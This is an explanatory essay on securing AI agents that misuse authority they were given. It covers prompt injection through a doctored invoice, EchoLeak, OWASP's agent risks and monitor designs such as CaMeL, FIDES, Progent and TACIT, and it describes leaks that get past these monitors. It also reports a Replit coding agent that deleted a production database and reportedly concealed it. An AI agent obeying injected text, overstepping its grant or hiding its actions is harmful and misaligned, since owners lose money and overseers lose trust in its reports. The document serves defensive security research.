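# AI agents that misuse authority they were given: what capability security limits and what it leaves

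## Agents, authority and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A tool is an outside function, such as a database query or a bank transfer, that gives the agent power over something that belongs to someone. Since the 1960s, computer security has dealt with programs that hold this kind of power on other people's behalf. One approach, capability security, gives a program explicit references to the particular things it needs and nothing else. Applied to agents, this method can do much to limit what they can access, but it does not ensure that they use that access well.

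Suppose a small company runs an agent that handles its supplier invoices. The agent can read the company mailbox, look up suppliers in a ledger and send payments from the company's bank account. A bookkeeper types a request to pay the week's invoices. The planner, the part of the agent that decides what to do next (usually a language model), issues a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function with given arguments. This first call is to search the mailbox for invoices. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the planner's input. The planner then issues another tool call to pay a printing firm 1,840 euros, and pays the remaining invoices the same way.

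The planner receives everything about the task as text, including the bookkeeper's request and mail from strangers. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an invoice could contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to pay all open bills to a new account. In his slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which overwrites the developer's instructions to the model, from indirect injection, which arrives through outside material, as the white type does. He also describes EchoLeak, a real attack in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant use the victim's own permissions to leak data, without the victim clicking anything.

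The sender of the doctored invoice has no access to the company's bank account but gets the money through the agent, which has access. Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed.

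Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. To learn which language features people used, Tymshare's engineers had the compiler write statistics to a file named STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

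SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Every check worked, and Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer lent it his own authority by running it, and Tymshare had given it the license. The compiler should have written statistics under the license and debugging output under the customer's authority, and the request to write to BILL would then have failed. But it could not specify to the operating system which authority a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program in this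 position, which someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could reject file names in SYSX, but the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging output code, and some people had good reason to write there. It could reject BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to amend the compiler for each new one. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities applied to a request. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and access rules also applied to things other than files.

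Capabilities prevent this confusion. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability to the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler would use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, so it would never apply one party's right to a name supplied by another. A customer without a capability to BILL could not direct debugging output there.

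A buggy compiler could still fill STAT with nonsense, of course. It holds that capability because writing to STAT is its job.

### Ambient authority, permission and authority

Ambient authority, the opposite of a capability, is authority that a program has because of whose account it runs under, whatever it is doing. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command shell passes `cp` the two file names as strings. `cp` has to find and open the files itself, so it must run with the power to open any file that the user could name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which give access to those files and no others. On an ordinary Unix system `cat` also has all the user's authority, but the copy would still work if `cat` had only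 the two descriptors.

An agent that logs in to the mailbox and the bank with its owner's full credentials is in the same position as `cp`. It reads an account number as a string and acts on it with the power to pay anyone. A Unix program that opens a file by name does not select which authority it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller et al., 2003) concludes that a system cannot prevent confused deputies unless each program has to make that selection for each access.

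Capabilities control access, but the sender of the doctored invoice had access only to the mailbox. He did have authority, which Miller and Shapiro, adapting earlier work, distinguish from permission. Permission is what an actor may do directly to things it can reach, while authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through others that act on its requests. In their example, Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file that lists user accounts, and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file but still no permission, and neither of them has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends partly on the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly on Alice's behavior.

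A stranger who writes to the company has permission only to deliver mail. If the planner follows instructions in that mail, the stranger also has authority over the bank account. A review of permissions would not reveal this, because no permission has changed. The extra authority comes from the planner's behaviour, and nobody can fully predict what a language model will do with a given text.

An analyst can still reason about the worst case. Miller and Shapiro explain that the analyst can ignore behaviour and look only at who holds access to what. This analysis is conservative, and for any given effect it gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Capability discipline is the practice of giving an agent only explicit, limited grants, enforced outside the model, with no ambient authority. It is a way to get more "no" answers. A grant is the set of capabilities or rules that an agent holds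 for a task, with its limits and expiry. Suppose the invoice agent's grant lets it pay eleven approved suppliers and nobody else. Provided that the agent cannot edit the list, no wording can turn a stranger's account number into a capability to pay a twelfth party.

For the eleven suppliers the answer is still "maybe".

### Authority that nobody granted, and granted authority misused

An agent can do harm by using authority that nobody meant it to have. Sotiropoulos gives an example of this, called identity and privilege abuse. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, where developers store their code. When the assistant hands a task to a lesser agent, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the lesser agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public. Tighter control over which agents hold which credentials would have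 stopped this.

An agent can also do harm with authority that its owner gave it on purpose. For example, the invoice agent pays an approved supplier for paper that never arrived. The amount is under the limit and the agent's access is valid, but the company loses money. This is authorised misuse, a harmful action that every permission check allows because the agent holds the authority.

Hardy's compiler is close to the border between these. Its license covered BILL, so in a narrow sense the compiler misused a right it held, but nobody at Tymshare had wanted customers' debugging output to go there. Capabilities solve the case by making the grant as narrow as the intention behind it. They help much less when any grant that could express the intention would also permit the harmful act.

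OWASP, a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams work from, has two categories that fall roughly on either side of this line. One is excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model malfunction, and traces it to three root causes:

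- Excessive functionality: a developer wants the agent to read documents but installs a tool that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications illustrates excessive agency with an assistant that summarises incoming mail through a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious message causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. A read-only plugin, a read-only login or a requirement that the user press "send" would each prevent this. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' views against thousands of real incidents, and excessive agency rose from sixth place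 to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The other category, tool misuse, belongs to a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper once systems began to plan and act by themselves. Sotiropoulos's slides describe tool misuse as the harmful use of valid tools, in sequences that stay "in policy" and within the right permissions. In his hypothetical example, a tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary", and an attacker's input leads the agent to count valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then emails the summary and the affected data to an outside address with a mail tool it is authorised to use. *OWASP ASI02*, a post from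 the software vendor Galileo by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, likewise describes the category as covering agents that stay within their authorised privileges.

So excessive agency is mostly a fault in what the agent has been granted, and the remedy is to grant it less. Tool misuse is a fault in how the agent uses what it has, and it can persist even after the grant is reduced. The two overlap. An agent with exactly the right tools and permissions still has excessive agency if nobody confirms its high-impact actions, and Bhavsar and colleagues include over-privileged access among the attack patterns for tool misuse. A rough test is more useful than the labels: whether the harmful action is still possible once the agent has lost every right its task does not need. The mail summariser could no longer send anything, but the invoice agent could still send money because that is its task.

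### Deceived, mistaken or pursuing a harmful aim

A planner may misuse its authority because somebody has deceived it. Prompt injection is one way to deceive it, but a deception need not contain any instruction. For example, a dishonest supplier on the approved list can quote a real order number and bill for goods it never delivered, a lie that human bookkeepers fall for too.

The planner may also make a mistake without anyone deceiving it. It might take a payment reminder for a new invoice and pay twice, or misread a decimal point. OWASP's account of excessive agency lists invented output from "just a poorly-performing model" among the common triggers, along with prompt injection.

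Or the planner may pursue a harmful aim, choosing an action because it serves a goal that its users did not set and would not accept. OWASP's agent list has an entry for rogue agents, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Their example is a coding agent at the software company Replit. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive said it then "hid it and lied about it". The deletion sounds like a mistake, but the reported concealment suggests something worse. Even the concealment is hard to interpret from outside, because a model can produce a false report without aiming to hide what it did.

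A payment log has the same difficulty. A wrong payment to an approved supplier looks the same in the log whether the planner was deceived, made a mistake or was pursuing a harmful aim. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A filter that catches injected instructions does not stop the planner from mistakenly paying an invoice twice. A more accurate model should make that mistake less often, but if it has a harmful aim, it would presumably be better at pursuing that too. A limit in the grant holds in all three cases, without anyone having to work out the cause. However, the grant must still include the authority the task requires, which here means the authority to pay invoices.

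Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language-model applications, argues in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. Even if the access controls work perfectly, the invoice agent can still pay any of eleven suppliers, up to the company's limit, for a bad reason. This is residual risk, meaning the harm that is still possible when a safeguard works as designed, and its likelihood. How large is that risk, and what must cover it?

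## What capability and information-flow designs guarantee

The white text on the stranger's invoice can affect the bank account because the planner reads it in the same stream as the bookkeeper's request. Training the model to ignore such text or filtering its input makes an attack less likely to work, but an attacker can keep sending invoices. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded. Attacks on it in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

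Several research groups have therefore stopped relying on the model to refuse. They use a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. Computer security has used such monitors since the 1970s, and the original requirements still apply. The monitor must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify.

The designs differ in what the monitor checks. Suppose the invoice agent is about to run `send_money(to, amount)` with the printing firm's account number and 1,840 euros, and the attacker wants his own account number in `to`.

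### A planner that never reads the mail

The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed, divides the work between two language models. As *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains, a privileged model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but can only return values. In the invoice agent, the privileged model would read the bookkeeper's request and plan to fetch the week's invoices, have the quarantined model extract an account number and an amount from each, and pay them. The privileged model refers to the extracted values by name and never reads them.

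The white text then reaches only a model that has no tools. It can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the ledger, because the privileged model wrote the plan before the invoice was opened. It can still corrupt a value. If the text causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, the plan puts that number in `to`.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds a check on the values. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, a policy function for that tool inspects the tags on the arguments. A policy for `send_money` could require the account number to come from the company's ledger. That policy would reject the number on the doctored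 invoice and accept the printing firm's number from the ledger.

The amount is harder to handle because it has to come from the invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the default policy as refusing any call whose arguments contain untrusted data, directly or indirectly. Under that policy, the agent could not pay anyone 1,840 euros if it got that amount from an invoice. To allow the payment, somebody has to write an exception into the policy that accepts an untrusted amount when the recipient is trusted.

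CaMeL also assumes the user's request is trustworthy. If the bookkeeper pastes a paragraph from a stranger's mail into her request, the interpreter treats the stranger's words as hers.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would let the data influence or reach something it shouldn't. CaMeL's tags are one form of it, and FIDES is another. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the planner looks at each result before it chooses the next step.

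A label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and anything that combines trusted with untrusted data gets U. The confidentiality part is a set of permitted readers, and combined data keeps only the readers its sources have in common. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The conversation's label combines the labels of everything in it. Each tool call the planner produces inherits this label, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a language model used.

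Before a call runs, the monitor can apply two rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the call and all its arguments have the label T.
- Data may go out through a channel, such as an email, only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader of the data.

With a simple planner, reading one invoice would make the conversation untrusted. Under the rule on consequential actions, the monitor would then refuse every later payment, including legitimate ones. FIDES avoids this by storing any tool result with a more restrictive label than the conversation's in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted, and the planner can still pass the variable to a tool. A policy can then treat each argument separately, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message while accepting an untrusted body.

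Sometimes the planner needs information about a document's contents, such as whether it is an invoice. A quarantined model can then read the document and answer yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because a single bit cannot hold an account number or an instruction. Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not use it in their tests.

### Rules on the call itself

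*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only the name of the tool and its arguments, without tracking where the data came from. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. For the invoice agent, a rule might allow `send_money` when `to` is one of eleven account numbers and `amount` is at most 5,000. The monitor applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. It then returns an error message so that the planner can try something else. The attacker's account number is not one of the eleven, so the monitor blocks the payment whatever persuaded the planner to attempt it.

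Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. In one example, the agent finds out that the user's handle on Slack, a messaging service, is "alice", and the model narrows the rule so that the agent can send Slack messages only to her.

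An attacker could try to manipulate this model too. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when it allows nothing that P did not. Anything else needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement: between approvals, the set of possible calls can only shrink.

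This guarantee covers only changes to the policy. If the first policy lets the agent pay anyone, the agent can do so from start to finish without violating the guarantee. A careless approver can also undo the guarantee.

### Code that cannot use what it was not given

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, the design closest to Hardy's idea of capabilities. The agent writes short programs in the programming language Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. Capabilities are variables in the program, and the program can affect the outside world only through them. A harness for the invoice agent could supply one object for each of the eleven suppliers, with a method that pays that supplier, and the program would then have no method for paying anyone else.

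The compiler also tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. In the paper's notation, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text and may use the capability `f`, such as a file. A function of type `String -> String` is pure, meaning it takes text and returns text without using any capability, so it can't write a file or send anything over the network.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When the agent opens a secret file, the contents arrive in a wrapper named `Classified`. The agent's program may apply pure functions to the contents, and the result stays wrapped. If the program prints the result, the user's terminal shows the text, but the model receives only "Classified(****)". The agent can also send wrapped text to a separate, trusted model for a summary, which comes back wrapped.

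Capabilities can also expire. A program requests access to a folder, uses it inside a block of code, and loses it when the block ends. The compiler rejects any program that would carry the access out of the block. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same Scala checking to tools, so a model can call a tool only where the program has the capability that tool requires.

Shi and colleagues assume an honest user and a hostile document, whereas Odersky and colleagues assume that the model itself may be hostile. In their system, TACIT, the compiler, the library of capabilities, the software that runs the programs and the separate model that reads secrets must all be trusted. Its guarantees exclude wrong results, leaks through timing, and whatever an outside command does once the agent has started it.

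### Tags on data and references to things

CaMeL calls its tags "capabilities", which can be confusing because Hardy and TACIT use the word for a reference that a program must hold in order to act at all. A CaMeL tag on an account number records where the number came from and who may see it, but gives nobody the right to pay that account.

A source tag and an object reference stop different things. Suppose a stranger's mail asks the agent to pay an approved supplier, the printing firm, for an order that does not exist. The object for paying the printing firm works regardless of why the program uses it. Progent's rule also allows the call, because the account number is on the list. A system that tracks sources could refuse because the amount or the decision to pay came from a stranger. For the same reason, it would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice that the printing firm sent from the same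 untrusted mailbox.

Capability and information-flow designs also fail differently when someone sets them up incorrectly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a forgotten label as trusted, so the monitor lets through something it should have stopped. In a capability design, if someone forgets to supply a reference, the agent can't do part of its job, which people tend to notice.

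A designer can combine capabilities with information-flow labels. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper is in effect a secrecy label that the compiler enforces. Garby and colleagues suggest that their label system could also express capabilities, as trusted tokens that a tool requires before it acts.

### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee in this field is noninterference, under which only inputs with the same label as an output, or a lower one, can influence that output. For the invoice agent, this would mean that nothing in a stranger's mail can affect an output that the system labels as trusted.

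Garby and colleagues prove a version of this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Their proof covers every program in the language, including agents that generate code and run it. They checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, and also verified the interpreter that calls the language model.

The theorem compares two runs. Let *e* be the agent's program and *C* its conversation with the model so far. An observer at level *m* sees every value whose label is *m* or lower, and nothing else. Write *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁ if the two programs look the same to this observer, and likewise for the conversations. A language model picks its words at random, so each run has a range of possible outcomes. Let *D*₀ and *D*₁ be the probabilities of those outcomes as the observer sees them. Leaving out a label that tracks the program's control flow, the theorem is

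*C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁ ⟹ *D*₀ ⌣ *D*₁.

The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". It takes the place of an equals sign because a program can get stuck or run forever, and then the probabilities of its outcomes add up to less than one. *D*₀ and *D*₁ are compatible if some *ω*, whose probabilities total at most one, gives each outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. If both runs always finish, *D*₀ and *D*₁ each add up to one, so both equal *ω* and therefore each other.

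If some runs don't finish, *D*₀ and *D*₁ can differ, but Garby and colleagues show that the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the differences in probability) is at most the average chance of not finishing. If each program fails to finish 10% of the time, the distance is at most 0.1. In practice, a stranger's mail might stop the agent from finishing its work.

Suppose `send_money` requires a trusted recipient and *m* is the level "trusted". If two runs differ only in what strangers wrote, the theorem guarantees that, apart from runs that never finish, each recipient has the same probability in both, so the strangers have no influence over whom the agent pays.

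These guarantees don't cover whether the agent should pay. A planner that pays every invoice twice regardless of untrusted input satisfies noninterference, and so does one that picks suppliers at random. If an employee mistypes an account number in the ledger, the number still counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues found a planner error of this kind while testing FIDES. A task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, but the subject line was hidden in a variable. The planner judged a payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password without looking at the subject. This broke no flow policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

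The theorem also depends on people having labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. If they have, and the plan contains no exceptions, the theorem holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

Real tasks often need exceptions. An agent that sorts mail may have to put a category from an untrusted message into the subject line of its reply. LLMbda's `endorse` command relabels untrusted data as trusted. The sender of the message controls at most three bits if the program accepts only eight fixed categories, but far more if it endorses a whole document. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't cause secrets to leak, but it does remove the protection against untrusted influence on whatever the program endorses.

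FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy stops the agent from copying a secret to a public place but not from revealing information through its choice of actions. For example, if the agent sends a reminder only when the balance is low, anyone who sees the reminder learns that the balance is low. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid the agent to write anywhere public once it had read a secret. Garby and colleagues respond that explicit secrecy is weakest where programs can treat code as data, as agents do. In LLMbda, a program can read sensitive material in a temporary copy of the conversation and discard the copy, so the main conversation does not pick up the material's label. This answers part of Costa and colleagues' objection, although the program must still label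 whatever it brings back to the main conversation.

### Two leaks in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL has no theorem of this kind, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for a secret to get past its tags.

One leak involves a step that the program skips. For example, a public variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the remaining "yes" reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL still treats the variable as public because it raises a variable's secrecy label only on the branch that the program takes, so the program can mail the answer to anyone. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this pattern in 1974. LLMbda prevents it by stopping any program that tries to change something public on the basis of a secret.

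The other leak comes from retries. When a plan fails, CaMeL has the privileged model write another, and ordinary Python code outside the tracking interpreter manages these attempts. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, which reveals one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate one bit per run, but CaMeL doesn't track the retry loop, so a program could test a different yes-or-no condition on each attempt. Twenty results are enough to work out a balance below a million euros to the nearest euro. Garby and colleagues keep their own agent's retries inside the tracked language. The agent tests its program on an artificial copy of the bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real one.

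Both leaks reveal secrets but don't redirect payments. A smaller fault could affect payments. When a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted, so a stranger's account number might pass a check. Tallam and Miller of SentinelAI say that the number of times a loop runs, whether an error occurs and how long a step takes can also reveal secrets.

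### Results on benchmarks

Most of the test results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated settings: banking, travel, Slack and an office workspace. Each trial pairs a legitimate task with an injected instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

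Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks. They paired 16 tasks with nine attacks each and ran every pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. The attack succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair. In that pair, the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced.

The total makes the result look stronger than it is. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never contain, so separating the planner from the data was generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs tested the labels much, and attacks succeeded in two of the 423 runs on those pairs. Even for the models that resisted every attack in this group, the 95% confidence interval for the resistance rate starts at 92.4%. The file attack failed on both retested models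 when the agent could no longer endorse data, but utility without attacks fell from 75% to 62.5% for one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other.

TACIT's custom test used a folder of secrets, with 131 trials for each of two models. With the wrapper on, no secret reached the agent's output. With it off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections but revealed secrets in two of the 11 trials in which the user's own request was malicious. MiniMax M2.5 failed three of the injection trials and eight of the malicious-request trials. In another test, on AgentDojo's four settings, one injection succeeded.

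Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, with no loss of utility. To simulate a careless user, they set the system to approve every expansion of the policy automatically. The result therefore didn't depend on a careful user, but monotonic confinement also had little to do with it. If an injection had persuaded the model to propose a rule for the attacker's account, the rule would have taken effect. The low rate shows mainly that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules and seldom fell for the attacks when updating them. The initial rules alone, with no updates, cut the rate to 2.5%.

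Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. Adaptive tests matter because earlier defences that train the model or filter its input had also looked strong on fixed sets of attacks, until other researchers designed attacks that broke most of a set of twelve such defences more than 90% of the time. But Narisetty and colleagues tested only one weak model with one hand-written adaptive attack template, and they call the result a single small-scale data point. They work for LaunchSafe, a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

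The AgentDojo benchmark is becoming less informative. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models with no added defence resisted every attack in a sample of 20 banking pairs. A strict list of allowed payees could not improve on that, and it reduced utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a model that resists them may still fail against new ones.

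AgentDojo's count of successful attacks can also be too high or too low. *NOMOS* (2026), which tests rules compiled from written policies, reports that the benchmark recorded a 10.5% attack success rate on the Slack tasks with a Llama model, although no malicious tool call had run. On the banking tasks it recorded no successes, yet some injected payments had gone to payees the user already knew. Costa and colleagues checked FIDES's results by hand and concluded that no attack had succeeded once the policy checks were on. Their count leaves out attacks that the policy permitted, such as some Slack messages without links. A zero in these tests therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but attacks the policy permitted may still have done harm.

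### Why accounts of CaMeL's cost differ

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and uses nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion when they switched on CaMeL's policy checks, from 32 of 48 runs to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5.

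These figures measure different things. The 77% comes from comparing CaMeL with an ordinary agent across all four settings, using OpenAI's o3 model. Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with and without policy checks, on banking tasks only. They also used only 16 tasks, each run three times. The 95% confidence interval around CaMeL's 37.5% with the checks on extends almost 27 percentage points either way, so "halved" is a rough estimate. Tallam and Miller give a third figure, 67%, but their reference for CaMeL leads to a different paper, so the figure is hard to interpret.

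The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. Costa and colleagues measured utility without attacks in each setting, using GPT-4o:

| Setting | Simple planner, no checks | Simple planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks did not reduce the number of tasks the simple planner completed in travel, where the policy lets many tools run on untrusted data as long as no secrets leak. In banking, they cut that number by more than half. An average over all four settings obscures this difference, and a test on banking alone shows close to the largest loss. FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding data in variables, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger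 reasoning model, FIDES's utility in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. Costa and colleagues examined FIDES's failures and found that many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the monitor blocks the payment, as the policy requires. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to pay the amounts due on the week's invoices is giving it such a task.

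## How a grant limits the worst outcome

A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices has to let the agent act on amounts that outsiders wrote. Once the policy makes that exception, source labels no longer stop a false invoice from an approved supplier, but the grant still limits the harm that invoice can cause.

### The worst permitted sequence

Let *G* be a grant and *H*(*G*) the set of all sequences of actions that the monitor would allow before the grant expires. Let *L*(*h*) be the harm that a sequence *h* does, in dollars for example. If enforcement holds, the harm cannot exceed

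*W*(*G*) = max *L*(*h*), taken over every *h* in *H*(*G*).

The formula does not depend on the planner, so the maximum holds whatever the planner has read or is trying to achieve. A narrower grant removes sequences from *H*(*G*), which can lower the maximum but never raise it. The company can calculate the maximum before choosing a model and doesn't have to recalculate it when the model changes. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of maximum for batches of payments. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and does not estimate how often that happens.

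Expected harm is a different quantity:

E[*L*] = Σ *p*(*h*) *L*(*h*),

where *p*(*h*) is the probability that the agent carries out *h*. That probability depends on the model, on who is attacking and on what arrives in the mailbox. If *q* is the chance that a run does any harm at all, expected harm is at most *q* × *W*(*G*). A company can reduce this figure by making misuse rarer or by lowering the ceiling, but the grant tells it only the ceiling.

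Some limits rest on probabilities instead. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives one that caps the number of steps in a run. Suppose each step has a probability *c* of ending the run in a loss of control and a probability *s* of ending it for any reason, including loss of control. The chance of losing control within *K* steps is then (*c*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ), and an operator can solve for the largest *K* that keeps this chance within a tolerance. If *c* is 0.1%, *s* is 10% and the tolerance is 0.5%, the limit is six steps. But if *c* is actually 1%, six steps carry a 4.7% risk. The paper therefore describes its bound as conditional on the model of hazards and "not a guarantee".

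*W*(*G*) does not depend on such estimates, but it does depend on working enforcement, which a small detail can undo. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that refuses any payment above $10 and any payment that would take the day's total above $100. It checks both limits before settling a payment. With the limits on, no sequence of requests should get past $100 in a day, provided that the agent cannot alter the server's code, keys or database. But each payment request names a policy mode, and one mode switches the limits off. Uddin and colleagues use this field to compare modes in experiments. In real use, an agent that could set it could remove both limits. They also report that the limits reduced total spending in their tests from $550 to $400, but that reduction depends on which requests they chose to send.

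### A payments agent with a $100,000 ceiling

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company keeps $2,000,000 in a bank account and has an agent pay its suppliers. The grant allows payments to 40 approved suppliers, up to $5,000 a payment and $20,000 a day, and it ends after five days. In the worst permitted sequence, the agent spends the full daily amount on each of the five days and the company owes none of it:

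5 × $20,000 = $100,000.

An agent with ambient authority, logged in with the finance director's credentials, could send the whole $2,000,000 to a stranger. Adding the limits one at a time shows which of them produce the difference:

| Limits in force | Most that can leave the account |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000, in one transfer |
| 40 suppliers, $5,000 a payment | $2,000,000, in 400 payments |
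| The same, plus $20,000 a day | $2,000,000, in 100 days |
| The same, plus an end after five days | $100,000 |

The total that can be stolen falls only when the daily limit and the end date apply together. The supplier list determines who can receive the money, which affects how easily it can be recovered. Under the payment limit, stealing the full daily amount takes at least four payments, so there is more to notice.

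The ceiling also depends on the grant's exact wording. If the daily limit resets at midnight and the grant runs for 120 hours from noon on Monday, it spans six dates, so the ceiling is $120,000. The monitor must also check and record each payment as one indivisible step, as Zheng and colleagues assume in their model. Otherwise, two payments submitted at the same moment could both pass against the same running total. If the company renews the grant without reviewing the payments, twenty grants in a row can empty the account.

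Suppose, again for illustration, that one grant in a hundred ends in the worst case and the others do no harm. The expected loss is $1,000 per grant, compared with $20,000 under ambient authority. If the rate is one in a thousand, the figures are $100 and $2,000. Nobody knows the right rate for a new agent, but the $100,000 ceiling doesn't depend on it. The ceiling does little for a company that cannot survive losing $100,000.

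### What the limit counts

The payments grant directly limits the money the company could lose. In other settings, the monitor may limit something only loosely related to the harm.

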